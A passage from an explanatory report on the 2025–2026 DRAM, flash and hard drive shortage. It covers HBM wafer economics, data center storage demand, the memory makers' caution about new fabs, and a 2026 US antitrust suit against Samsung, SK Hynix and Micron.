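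Then the price of server DDR5 rose sharply. TrendForce expected HBM3E to sell for only one to two times as much as server DDR5 by the end of 2026, so a wafer of HBM would bring in between a third and two thirds as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5. Some chipmakers were already moving capacity back to DDR5. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer used for 64-gigabyte server modules began to bring in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, and was also more profitable. By the second quarter, TechInsights found that HBM was selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, even though it cost about three times as much to make.

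HBM had become less profitable than DDR5 because its makers set prices once a year, while conventional DRAM prices could rise every quarter. Micron could not simply drop its HBM orders, because by December 2025 it had agreed on the price and volume of its entire 2026 supply. But the makers were still negotiating HBM orders for 2027, and TrendForce expected them to divide their wafers between the two products according to the prices they could get. That would push up HBM prices, because AI companies would have to outbid buyers of server memory for the same capacity.

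Phone and PC makers might not have gained much if AI companies had ordered less HBM. Chipmakers would probably have used many of the spare wafers for server DDR5, which was in short supply and paid better.

### Did HBM cause the shortage on its own?

Sales figures from later in 2026 suggest that HBM was not the only cause of the shortage, although some accounts blame it alone. 凤凰网 reported Counterpoint's finding that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter. DDR revenue rose by 500% and LPDDR revenue by almost 400%, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell.

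Counterpoint's earlier data give a rough idea of the size of the fall. Counterpoint Research (2025) put SK Hynix's DRAM revenue at $13.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which was 35% of the market, and said that HBM accounted for 40% of it. SK Hynix had 56% of the HBM market, according to Counterpoint Research. The calculation runs as follows:

- whole DRAM market: $13.7 billion ÷ 0.35 ≈ $39 billion
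- whole HBM market: $13.7 billion × 0.40 ÷ 0.56 ≈ $9.8 billion
- HBM's share: 9.8 ÷ 39 ≈ 25%

A year later the DRAM market was worth almost $200 billion. If HBM revenue had doubled to about $20 billion, its share of the market would have fallen to around 10%.

TrendForce still expected HBM's share of wafers to rise during 2026. Revenue also depends on prices, and GamesBeat reported that in the second quarter HBM prices were lower than a year earlier while conventional DRAM prices were surging. Even a shortage caused entirely by HBM could have produced the same pattern, since moving wafers to HBM makes conventional DRAM scarcer and more expensive.

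Cloud companies' orders for ordinary server modules are better evidence. TrendForce found that these orders helped drive up prices in the last quarter of 2025 and again in the third quarter of 2026. In the later quarter, SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose faster than Samsung's or Micron's because it sharply raised prices for North American cloud companies. In TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, Counterpoint's Brady Wang attributed "unprecedented demand for conventional DRAM" to AI agents. Counterpoint found that AI data centers had gone from four GPUs for each CPU to two, and were moving toward one. Each additional CPU needs its own conventional DRAM.

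The most advanced AI systems also use a lot of conventional DRAM. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR, a type of conventional DRAM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per terabyte as conventional DRAM, the rack's HBM takes as much as 62 terabytes of conventional DRAM would. The LPDDR can therefore account for nearly half of the wafers needed for the rack's memory.

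HBM may take more wafers from ordinary memory in 2027. TrendForce expected HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 22% to 30% that year, as the chips get larger and AI companies order more of them. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, conventional DRAM would lose about a tenth of its wafers, twice the proportion it was expected to lose in 2026.

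## Why did flash storage and hard drives run short too?

AI data centers need storage as well as working memory, and by the end of 2025 they were ordering more storage than manufacturers could supply. Large hard drives became scarce first. Cloud companies then ordered high-capacity SSDs instead, and flash makers filled some of those orders by supplying fewer SSDs for PCs. HBM contributed only indirectly. Flash and DRAM come from different production lines, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both, and DRAM was more profitable.

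### What AI data centers store

Before training a model, a company collects web pages, books, images and videos, and it usually keeps the originals in case it needs to process them again. During training it regularly saves a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a broken machine does not cost weeks of work. Once the model is in use, the data center also has to store conversations, uploaded files, the images and videos that the model makes, and logs of what each machine did. Operators differ in the details, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

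| Data | Usual place |
|---|---|
| Original training data | hard drives |
| Training data in use | SSDs |
| Latest checkpoints | SSDs |
| Older checkpoints, logs and backups | hard drives |
| Finished models, ready to load | SSDs |
| Caches of paused conversations | DRAM, then SSDs |

In most of these cases, the choice between an SSD and a hard drive depends on speed. A finished model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, but a checkpoint also includes the training program's records for each weight, which can bring it to about 1 terabyte. A single hard drive would need about an hour to write that much, and a fast SSD less than two minutes. Operators spread the work over many drives, but expensive GPUs may still have to wait for some of it. An SSD can read back the 43-gigabyte cache of a very long conversation in about three seconds, while a single hard drive would take two and a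 half minutes, far too long for a user waiting for an answer.

Keeping caches on flash was fairly new in January 2026. Nvidia presented a storage system for this at CES, and Wccftech's *Phison shifts NAND supply to prepayment model* linked it to expectations that AI would need much more flash. PC Gamer's *Many consumer electronics manufacturers will go bankrupt or exit product lines* relays a summary of an interview with Khein-Seng Pua, the chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs the controllers in many SSDs. According to the summary, Pua said that each Vera Rubin unit would need over 20 terabytes of SSD storage, and that tens of millions of units would use about 20% of the previous year's world flash output.

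Ten million units with 20 terabytes each would hold 200 exabytes, so the estimate implies a world output of about 1,000 exabytes. If a "unit" is one GPU, ten million would fill about 139,000 racks. Micron only began shipping HBM4 for these systems in March 2026, so the systems can have contributed to the January shortage only through advance orders.

### How the hard drive shortage spread to flash

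Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, told investors on an earnings call that the company was "pretty much sold out for calendar 2026". It had firm orders from its seven largest customers and long-term agreements, covering both volume and price, with two of them for 2027 and one for 2028, according to the transcript quoted in *Western Digital is already sold out of hard drives for all of 2026* (2026). The results published by Western Digital (2026) on January 29 also show strong demand. Quarterly revenue had risen 25% in a year to $3.02 billion, and the company expected growth of about 40% in the next quarter.

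Seagate had sold out too. The two companies make most of the world's hard drives and neither was rushing to expand, so cloud companies that needed more drives had few other suppliers.

By November 2025, cloud companies were already moving orders to enterprise SSDs because of the hard drive shortage, according to TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025). They wanted to avoid long waits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Phison CEO confirms NAND prices have more than doubled*. They usually chose four-bit flash, known as QLC, which is still much faster than a hard drive and stores a third more data than three-bit flash in the same number of cells. The largest QLC drives could hold more than 120 terabytes, about four times as much as a large hard drive, so they also saved space. But buyers soon had to wait for QLC too, and Tom's Hardware mentioned an earlier report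 of a two-year backlog.

Even a small shift from hard drives to SSDs would take a lot of flash. Hard drive makers shipped 340 exabytes in the third quarter of 2024, or about 1,360 a year at that rate. If data centers moved 5% of that yearly capacity to SSDs, they would need 68 exabytes of flash, about 7% of the world output that Pua's estimate implies.

On January 5, 2026, TrendForce reported that flash makers were moving supply from consumer SSDs to data center SSDs to earn more, and that high-capacity QLC was especially scarce. It forecast that prices would rise more for PC drives than for any other flash product that quarter. Yet it expected demand for those drives to fall, because PC makers were shipping fewer laptops and giving some cheaper models less storage. Flash for phones was also in short supply despite weak demand. Extra consumer buying therefore cannot explain these shortages.

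Companies further down the supply chain made the same choice. Phison was deliberately cutting shipments to retailers in favor of business and industrial customers, according to Han in *NAND prices double in six months; Phison CEO predicts years-long shortages*. Electronics stores in Japan were already limiting purchases of hard drives, Reuters reported in its investigation of the supply crisis. Ark, a PC shop in Tokyo's Akihabara district, had limited customers to eight hard drives, SSDs and memory products in total since November 1, according to a sign outside the shop. Most people need fewer than eight for a home PC, so the limit was probably aimed at resellers and hoarders, and it is weak evidence of how short supplies were. Clerks at five shops told Reuters that shortages had pushed up prices, and at some stores a third of the products had sold out.

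### Why flash makers could not catch up

Flash output was still growing, but data center demand was growing much faster. TrendForce reported that Kioxia expected the market, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the high teens in 2026, up from the mid-teens in 2025. Sandisk had raised its forecast for data center demand growth in two steps, from around 25% to around 60%, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan's Phison Reportedly Follows Key Suppliers Kioxia, Sandisk with New Prepayment Policy* (2026). If data centers already used a third of the world's flash and their demand rose by 60%, they would take an extra 20% of the previous year's output. That would use up the whole expected increase and leave other buyers with slightly less than before.

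TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (February 2, 2026) reported that orders for flash far exceeded production capacity. Memory makers were nevertheless spending little on new flash lines, and some were converting parts of their existing lines to DRAM, which they expected to be more profitable. Makers could raise flash output only by upgrading their manufacturing processes.

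Converting a flash line to DRAM takes more work than switching from one kind of DRAM to another. Flash makers stack cells in hundreds of layers, which requires machines that deposit many thin films and etch very deep holes through them. DRAM depends more on printing very small patterns and building a tiny capacitor for each cell. The maker can reuse some of the equipment but has to replace much of the rest. Its most valuable gain is the cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines. TrendForce had said in November that DRAM makers were short of cleanroom space, and a new hall takes years to build.

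Manufacturers upgrade a flash production line by adding layers to the chips or storing more bits in each cell. Moving from 218 to 332 layers, for example, would fit roughly 50% more bits on each wafer. But the manufacturer has to install new equipment first, and taller stacks take longer to build.

Only companies that make both flash and DRAM could convert flash lines to DRAM. Kioxia and Sandisk, which share factories in Japan, make no DRAM and were expanding their flash production. Borecraft's *Kioxia ramps 332-layer NAND as Samsung and SK Hynix pull back* put the planned cut in flash wafers for 2026 at about 4.5% for Samsung and 10% for SK Hynix. Borecraft is a hardware blog, so these figures are less certain than TrendForce's. Samsung had about 27% of flash revenue at the end of 2025 and SK Hynix 22%. If their shares of wafers were similar, the cuts would remove about 3% of the world's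 flash wafers (0.27 × 4.5 + 0.22 × 10 ≈ 3.4). The conversions made the shortage worse, but the jump in data center orders was much larger.

The DRAM shortage also made some SSDs more expensive to build, because many contain a DRAM chip for temporary storage. Kioxia has to buy these chips from other companies, and one of its executives said their rising price was having "a tangible impact" on costs.

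### Was all the flash for 2026 already sold?

PC Gamer's *Memory manufacturer Kioxia reveals its entire NAND flash production volume for 2026* reported that Shunsuke Nakato, who runs Kioxia's memory business, told the South Korean outlet Digital Daily in January that the year's production had sold out. TrendForce attributed the claim that all capacity had sold out to Investing.com. SemiMedia's *NAND flash prices seen rising amid AI-driven demand and output cuts* (2026) was more cautious, reporting on January 22 that capacity was close to fully booked and that prices in some annual contracts were likely to rise by as much as 30%. When it later published its results, Kioxia said that demand would exceed supply in 2026. Whichever wording is closer to what Nakato said, Kioxia probably had very little left to sell by late January.

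Other makers were in a similar position. According to Reuters, SK Hynix had said in October 2025 that all its chips for 2026 had sold out. Pua went further on a Phison earnings call, saying that "every NAND manufacturer told us 2026 sold out", although Han's article has "most" instead of "every". Pua had good contacts because Phison had agreements with six flash suppliers, but his account was secondhand. Phison was also benefiting from the shortage and attributed part of its higher profit margin to rising memory prices.

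Phone makers, PC makers and companies like Phison had also ordered some of the sold-out flash, so it would not all go to data centers. Phison had secured most of its 2026 supply in mid-2025, when demand was weak, but still did not have enough.

Pua also supplied one of the most quoted prices of the shortage. A 1-terabit chip of three-bit flash rose 123%, from $4.80 in July 2025 to $10.70 in November. A 1-terabyte SSD needs eight of these chips, so its flash went from about $38 to $86. Tom's Hardware mistakenly printed the price as that of a 1-terabyte chip, which would make flash seem to cost an eighth of its actual price. The increase is plausible, since Reuters reported that TrendForce had also found that some memory prices had more than doubled since February 2025.

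Early in 2026, flash suppliers began asking customers to pay in advance. The strongest evidence is a February 23 notice in which Phison asked its customers to prepay or pay sooner, explaining that its key suppliers had tightened their payment terms. Two Asian news outlets, cited by TrendForce, named the suppliers as Kioxia, which wanted payment before shipment, and Sandisk, which wanted full payment to reserve supply for one to three years.

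Pua had made a similar claim that suppliers were demanding three years of cash up front. *Phison CEO thinks NAND shortages could shut down entire consumer electronics companies*, from Tom's Hardware, reports him as saying this about "at least one" supplier, while the summary relayed by PC Gamer applies it to memory manufacturers in general. Sandisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, confirmed at an investor event in February that the company was moving to multi-year contracts and discussing terms of one to five years. TrendForce's account of his remarks does not mention prepayment, so the evidence for the three-year demand still comes from Pua and the news reports.

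### How flash and DRAM prices parted in autumn 2026

Flash and DRAM prices rose together for most of 2026, but TechRadar reported that a widely followed flash price stopped rising in October after 21 months. It is the contract price of a 128-gigabit chip that stores two bits per cell, an older type used in memory cards and USB drives. The chip cost only $2.18 in January 2025, according to *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?* (Ehsan, 2026). The table compares its price with that of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs.

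| Contract price, 2026 | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 128-gigabit chip | $30.61 | $30.61 | $28.20 |
| DRAM, 8-gigabit DDR4 chip | about $26.00 | $27.50 | $28.00 |

The flash price fell by about 8% in November, while the DRAM price set another record. But that flash price is for an old memory card chip, which is a poor guide to the flash in data centers. Ehsan blamed the fall on weak demand for PCs. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) said customers had switched to other kinds of flash because the chip had become so expensive and hard to find, which is a better explanation for this chip.

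Weak PC demand is a more convincing explanation for the roughly 20% fall in the spot price of newer 512-gigabit flash from mid-October. Ferreira's *SSDs, laptops, and phones may get cheaper as consumer NAND spot pricing* (2026) described a growing split between consumer and data center flash. Large buyers were still paying more overall. In November TrendForce forecast that flash contract prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter, down from the 15–20% it had expected in October, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026).

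Chinese cloud companies were one reason the flash market weakened before the DRAM market. They could not get enough GPUs and had large stocks of memory, so they ordered less flash and DRAM. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that North American companies bought the server DRAM that the Chinese companies gave up, but their extra SSD orders did not make up for the Chinese cuts. China's YMTC was also making more flash and had become more willing to negotiate on price. TrendForce expected a flash surplus in 2027.

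Chipmakers could still bring in much more revenue from a wafer of DRAM than from a wafer of flash. On the spot market in late November, a 16-gigabit DDR5 DRAM chip cost $60.33, while a 512-gigabit flash chip cost $13.79. At those prices, if every chip worked, a wafer with 900 of the DRAM chips would sell for about $54,000, and a wafer with 1,500 of the smaller flash chips would sell for about $21,000.

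## Why did memory and storage makers not rush to add capacity?

In January 2026 DRAM makers could not have added much capacity within the year, even with unlimited money. A new fab takes years to build, and they had almost no empty cleanroom space to fill with machines. They lacked that space partly because they had slowed or stopped construction after memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023. Late in 2025 Samsung was still telling investors that it would expand cautiously. Physical limits mattered less for flash and hard drive makers, who held back more out of caution.

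### How long a new fab takes

A chipmaker first needs a site with permits, clean water and a very large supply of electricity. It then builds the factory and fits out the cleanroom, which usually takes a year and a half to two years. It installs hundreds of machines, some of which it has to order a year or more ahead, and runs test wafers until enough of the chips work. Customers also test the chips in their own products before ordering in quantity, a step called qualification.

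SK Hynix built its M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, about as fast as a fab can be built. It restarted construction in April 2024, opened the cleanroom in October 2025 and planned to start its first wafers in February 2026, 22 months after the restart. Micron's project near Syracuse, New York, is much slower. Micron announced it in October 2022 and broke ground on January 16, 2026. Eastland's *Micron says AI-driven memory crunch is ‘unprecedented’* reported that the first wafers would come out by 2030. Micron plans four DRAM fabs there for $100 billion, or $25 billion each.

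A company can save years by buying an existing building. The day after the New York ceremony, Micron announced that it would pay $1.8 billion for a plant in Taiwan belonging to PSMC, one of the island's smaller memory makers. It expected meaningful output of DRAM wafers there in the second half of 2027. But few such buildings come up for sale, and the price did not include the machines Micron would need to make its own DRAM.

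These were the main DRAM projects in January 2026, with the dates the companies were then giving. Several of those dates had already moved.

| Project | Date given by January 2026 | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | first wafers in February 2026 | completion in early 2025 |
| SK Hynix, first fab at Yongin | opening in February 2027 | opening in May 2027 |
| Micron, first new fab in Idaho | production in 2027 | production in 2025 |
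| Micron, purchased plant in Taiwan | output in second half of 2027 | – |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | operation in 2028 | Samsung paused work in early 2024 |
| Micron, new plant in Japan | shipments in second half of 2028 | – |
| Micron, New York | first wafers by 2030 | start of construction in 2024 |

The planned dates for new factories had slipped while memory was cheap, and some moved forward once it became scarce. In December 2025 Micron moved the first wafers from Idaho from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year. SK Hynix gained a similar amount of time, three months, at Yongin. Once construction is under way, extra spending can probably save only small amounts of time like these, and large shipments still begin many months after a cleanroom opens.

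M15X was the only new fab in the table that could add output in 2026, and SK Hynix planned to use it for HBM. On January 7, TrendForce's *Memory Shortages Reportedly Spark CSP Buying Spree* (2026) cited a Commercial Times report that extra capacity from Samsung and Micron would make no significant difference until the second half of 2027.

In November 2025, TrendForce forecast that DRAM makers' capital spending would rise 14% in 2026, from $53.7 billion to $61.3 billion, but add little to the number of bits produced. Much of the money was going into better manufacturing processes and equipment for HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix had room to expand their lines slightly, while Micron had to wait for its new factory in Idaho.

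Memory makers can increase output without a new building by switching to a manufacturing process that fits more bits on each wafer. SK Hynix told investors it would convert about half of its conventional DRAM capacity to its newest process, 1c. If 1c fits 30% more bits on a wafer, converting half the capacity would raise conventional DRAM output by 15%. But production lines make less while engineers change the machines, and SK Hynix said it would not meet customers' demand even with the conversion.

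TrendForce predicted that the supply of memory would grow by 23% in 2026 and demand by 35%, according to PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028*. Growth of 23% is fast by most standards, but even if supply and demand had been in balance the year before, makers could meet only about 91% of demand in 2026 (1.23 ÷ 1.35).

### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Memory from one maker is much like memory from another, so buyers choose largely on price. An idle fab costs nearly as much to own as a running one. Makers therefore tend to keep producing when demand weakens, and prices can fall below cost. Qimonda, the former memory business of the German chipmaker Infineon, became insolvent in 2009. Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. Another glut followed a few years later, when the surviving makers competed to increase supply, according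 to midpage's case summary of *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics* (2022).

The most recent slump began with a shortage during the pandemic, when customers ordered more memory than they needed and stockpiled it. When their own sales weakened, they stopped ordering and used up their stock instead. By the end of 2022 memory sales had fallen by almost a third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron team up to block memory hoarding*, and prices had collapsed too.

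Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and it made an operating loss of $5.7 billion. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023, or about $6 billion. Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won, or about $11 billion, although the division also makes chips other than memory. The three companies together lost about $23 billion in roughly a year, more than a new fab would have cost.

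Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all cut investment as well as production. Micron reduced its capital spending from about $12 billion to $7 billion. SK Hynix stopped work on its M15X plant in 2023. Samsung paused construction of its P5 plant early in 2024 and did not decide to resume until November 2025. If it had kept building, P5 might have opened in 2026 instead of 2028.

So the lack of cleanrooms in January 2026 was a real limit, but the makers' own earlier decisions had helped to create it. Those decisions made sense when the companies were losing billions of dollars. They are harder to justify for 2024 and most of 2025, when the makers were profitable again and Micron was already warning that HBM was squeezing the supply of other memory.

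### What Samsung and SK Hynix told investors

In November 2025, with DRAM prices climbing steeply, Samsung said at a Morgan Stanley investor event that it would put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion. TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025) reported the statement, citing the South Korean newspaper Hankyung. In the English version that PC Gamer published, Samsung promised to "minimize the risk of oversupply" by balancing customer demand against pricing.

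This statement is the clearest evidence that Samsung was holding back by choice. However, it comes secondhand and in translation, and Samsung was addressing investors, who remember the slump and like to hear that a company will protect its profits. Samsung also decided that same month to resume work on P5, which would not produce anything until 2028. It was probably willing to build for the long term but not to rush to add capacity for 2026 and 2027.

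Samsung also said it could meet only about 70% of the DRAM orders it received. That figure probably exaggerates the shortage, because buyers who expect to receive less than they order have a reason to order more than they need. The chipmakers had seen in 2022 how quickly such orders can disappear.

SK Hynix's message was different, although accounts of the makers' caution often group the two companies together. It planned to invest about 30% of its revenue in 2026 and said that even so "it will be difficult to resolve the supply shortage". That sounds more like a shortage of factory space than an attempt to limit supply. It also expected DRAM prices to keep rising for several years.

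When prices soar, a promise to invest a share of revenue commits a company to spending much more. SK Hynix took 28.7% of a DRAM market worth almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $57 billion. Thirty percent of that is $17 billion for one quarter, close to the $20.5 billion that TrendForce had expected it to spend on DRAM in the whole year. By then the makers had more money than they could quickly spend on new factories.

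### Why a maker might lose money by expanding

A maker that decides to build a fab today will start selling the fab's output in about three years, and nobody knows what prices will be then. The extra memory will also push down the price of everything else the company sells.

Suppose the world buys 25 billion DRAM chips a year at $10 each, and one maker sells 10 billion of them, a share close to Samsung's. A new fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month would add about 1 billion chips a year, or 4% of world supply. If each extra 1% of supply lowers the price by 2%, the new fab would lower it by 8%. Suppose also that each new chip costs $3 to make, not counting the building and machines. The table shows the yearly result if the starting price is still $10 when the fab opens, and if it has dropped to $5.

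| Each year, in billions of dollars | Price still $10 | Price down to $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the new chips | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Lost revenue on the old chips | −8.0 | −4.0 |
| Cost of making the new chips | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Result for the established maker | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Result for a newcomer with no old chips | 6.2 | 1.6 |

Even if the shortage lasts, the established maker loses money before counting the cost of the fab. A newcomer earns $6.2 billion a year. A fab costs $15–20 billion, according to plaintiffs in a lawsuit reported by Notebookcheck, so the newcomer would recover that cost in two and a half to just over three years. If memory prices halve, it would need at least nine years.

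The result depends heavily on how sharply prices respond to new supply. If each extra 1% of supply lowers the price by only 1%, the established maker gains $2.6 billion a year from building at a price of $10 and loses $0.2 billion at $5. Building then looks like a reasonable bet that the shortage will last. The example also leaves out real companies' worry about permanently losing customers to a rival that does build.

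The makers can hold back without agreeing to do so. Each can weigh the profit from new capacity against the loss on its existing sales, and decide on its own to wait. Buyers still pay more than they would if ten smaller companies made the world's DRAM, because a smaller company loses much less on its existing sales when the price falls and so has more reason to add capacity.

### Flash and hard drives

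TrendForce expected capital spending on flash to rise only 5% in 2026, from $21.1 billion to $22.2 billion, even though it thought the surge in demand would last. It said years of volatile markets had made many suppliers more cautious.

The companies' plans differed widely, though. Kioxia and Sandisk, which make no DRAM, planned to raise their joint investment by 41% to $4.5 billion. That increase of about $1.3 billion was larger than the whole industry's, so the other makers together must have been planning to spend slightly less than in 2025. Micron planned to spend 63% more, but TrendForce expected Samsung and SK Hynix, which were concentrating on DRAM and HBM, to cut or limit their investment.

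Those two companies chose to limit flash production. Kioxia and Sandisk spent more to expand theirs, but too late to produce much more flash in January 2026.

Seagate and Western Digital were more explicit, telling investors that they would meet demand by fitting more data on each hard drive, without building many more drives. Seagate's newest drives use a tiny laser to heat each spot on the disc as they write to it, which allows a more stable magnetic material and smaller bits. When a factory replaces a 30-terabyte drive with a 40-terabyte one, it ships a third more capacity with the same number of drives, without a new assembly line.

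Improving hard drives to hold more data is usually cheaper than expanding factories, but customers have to test each new kind of drive, and output grows only as fast as engineers can improve the technology. The makers were cautious largely because they had spent more than a decade closing factories. As SSDs replaced hard drives in PCs, shipments fell from about 650 million drives in 2010 to about 130 million a year by 2024. A new factory would depend on a few cloud companies continuing to buy, although some of them were already signing agreements for 2027 and 2028.

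### The makers that did expand

Memory makers raised their spending plans as the shortage grew worse. On its December 2025 earnings call, Micron raised its capital budget for the financial year from $18 billion to $20 billion. In January 2026, SK Hynix brought forward the opening of its Yongin factory and announced a 19 trillion won plant for packaging chips, including HBM. The packaging plant would not add wafers, but SK Hynix would have had little reason to open Yongin sooner if it planned to keep supply tight.

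Micron's Manish Bhatia told Eastland that almost all of the company's new wafer capacity would be in the United States, while its Asian sites moved to newer technology. Micron wanted to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States and had a $6.2 billion government award and a 35% tax credit to help pay for it. The subsidies made expansion cheaper, but they also steered it toward sites where Micron had to build from the ground up. The Taiwanese purchase, announced a day after the interview, was an exception and would supply memory years before the New York site.

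A far larger plan followed in July 2026, when South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, joined Samsung and SK Hynix in announcing an 800 trillion won chip expansion, the country's biggest ever, according to Lin (2026), in *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure*. By September the concern about building too much was back. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counted future overcapacity among the risks that the AI boom had created.

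China's CXMT and YMTC had a newcomer's incentive to expand because they had smaller existing sales to protect, and their government wanted the country to make its own chips. TrendForce named YMTC, Kioxia and Sandisk as the most assertive investors in flash. In September 2025, YMTC set up a company for a third fab complex in Wuhan. At the end of December, CXMT applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai, largely to upgrade its production lines and develop new DRAM. In January, *Memory chip super cycle opens door for China to challenge South Korea* (NewMaxx, 2026) shared a DigiTimes extract warning that a long shortage could help Chinese makers enter the market and close the technology gap.

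They were too small to end the shortage in 2026. If CXMT made about 8% of the world's DRAM, in line with its share of revenue, a 30% increase in its output would raise world supply by only 2.4%. TrendForce forecast that demand would grow 12 percentage points faster than supply. American export controls also kept both companies from buying some of the machines they needed for advanced memory, though both still made progress during 2026.

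### Did the DRAM makers agree to limit supply?

On June 25, 2026, 14 people and three small PC businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in California. They accused the companies of conspiring since 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM and raise its price, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing. They argued that the companies had cut supply "contrary to all economic and business logic", according to the complaint as quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) reports their argument that in a truly competitive market, at least one maker would have produced more to win sales and the others would have followed.

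The accusation has a precedent in a DRAM cartel that the US Department of Justice began investigating in 2002. According to the State of Delaware's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006), several companies and 12 individuals pleaded guilty and paid more than $730 million in fines. The companies included Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix). TechSpot also lists Micron, but Micron avoided criminal charges by cooperating with the investigators.

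In a later case, buyers accused the same three companies of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018, but an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2022. American law allows competitors to watch one another and make the same move, as long as they do not agree to do so. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to behavior that would make little sense without one.

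The companies asked the court to dismiss the new case for the same reasons, calling it "essentially a repackaged version" of the old one (Vickers, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*). They said booming AI demand was the obvious explanation for their actions.

On November 14 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the DRAM supply conspiracy suit against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The fullest account is LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), and Caixin's *存储三巨头三星、SK海力士、美光遭反垄断诉讼 美法院驳回撤诉申请* (2026) reports the same ruling and main grounds. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they make a conspiracy plausible. Wise did not accept all of the plaintiffs' arguments.

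| The plaintiffs' claim | Judge Wise's view |
|---|---|
| All three cut production in 2022–2023 | similar enough in timing to count as parallel conduct |
| All three moved capacity to HBM | not enough alone, because HBM was more profitable at first |
| All three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4 | supports the claim |
| All three withdrew from DDR3, an older type | set aside, because Micron kept making it |
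| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new fabs | supports the claim |
| None expanded conventional DRAM despite record prices | supports the claim, together with long HBM contracts and the end of Micron's Crucial brand |
| All three began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | "strongly" supports the claim |
| Executives met at industry conferences | not relied on |

Wise, discussing the delayed fabs, cited a 1990 petroleum case in which an appeals court noted that companies cannot easily reverse changes in refinery capacity. She considered the decision whether to build a chip factory comparable. A company that gives up capacity for years while its rivals can still build takes a large risk, and an agreement with those rivals would remove much of it.

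The companies' finances may also explain some of the delays. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were losing billions of dollars in 2023, and each had good reason to stop building regardless of what the others did. SK Hynix restarted M15X in 2024, well before the shortage made headlines. A company with a large market share can lose money by adding supply, so the claim that no maker would have refused to expand without an agreement is too strong. Samsung's reluctance to sign long contracts for conventional DRAM, which the plaintiffs count against it, could also arise without an agreement, because a seller that expects prices to rise would rather wait.

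The companies' questions about how buyers planned to use the memory they ordered are harder to judge. Tom's Hardware described the checks as a way to stop hoarding, and after the false orders of the pandemic every maker had a motive to ask. That motive would not explain why three competitors adopted nearly identical questions at about the same time, if they did. Wise pointed out that AI demand had been booming for years before the questions appeared. She also held that the plaintiffs did not need direct evidence that the companies had exchanged information.

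In October, after Elon Musk criticized what Samsung and SK Hynix were charging, semiconductor analyst Jim Handy gave the ordinary market explanation for high prices. He told Lee (2026), in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing*, that if a supplier charged less than its competitors, the first buyers would quickly take everything it had. This explains why nobody cuts prices in a shortage, but not why nobody had built more factories.

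Criminal investigators were looking at the small interface chips that pass data between processors and memory, rather than at memory chips themselves. In January 2026, *US DOJ investigating Renesas on suspicion of semiconductor price-fixing* (Vasant, 2026) reported a search at the American offices of Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker. *Rambus Being Probed By DOJ Antitrust Unit* (Perlman, 2026) reported that Rambus, an American chip company, had received a grand jury subpoena. On July 15, South Korean prosecutors raided the local operations of both companies and of China's Montage, according to *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas* (Hsiao, 2026). Price-fixing of interface chips could make memory modules somewhat more expensive, but it would not explain a DRAM shortage.

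As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether the three DRAM makers had broken the law. Their answers to the complaint were due on December 7, and the judge had set the first case management conference for January 12, 2027.

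## Was AI the only cause?

Several things besides AI data centers contributed to the memory shortage of January 2026. The big three DRAM makers were retiring DDR4, PC sales had jumped as Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, worried buyers were stockpiling, and American export controls were holding back Chinese chipmakers. But these causes were too small, or affected too few products, to explain why DRAM, flash and hard drives all ran short at once.

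### The retirement of DDR4

DDR4, an older type of memory chip, became scarce months before the general shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had told customers by early 2024 that they would phase it out, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Delay Phase-out to 2026* (2025). By July 2025 they planned to make their last shipments between December 2025 and April 2026, according to TrendForce's *DDR4 Exit Timeline Unfolds for Top Memory Makers* (2025).

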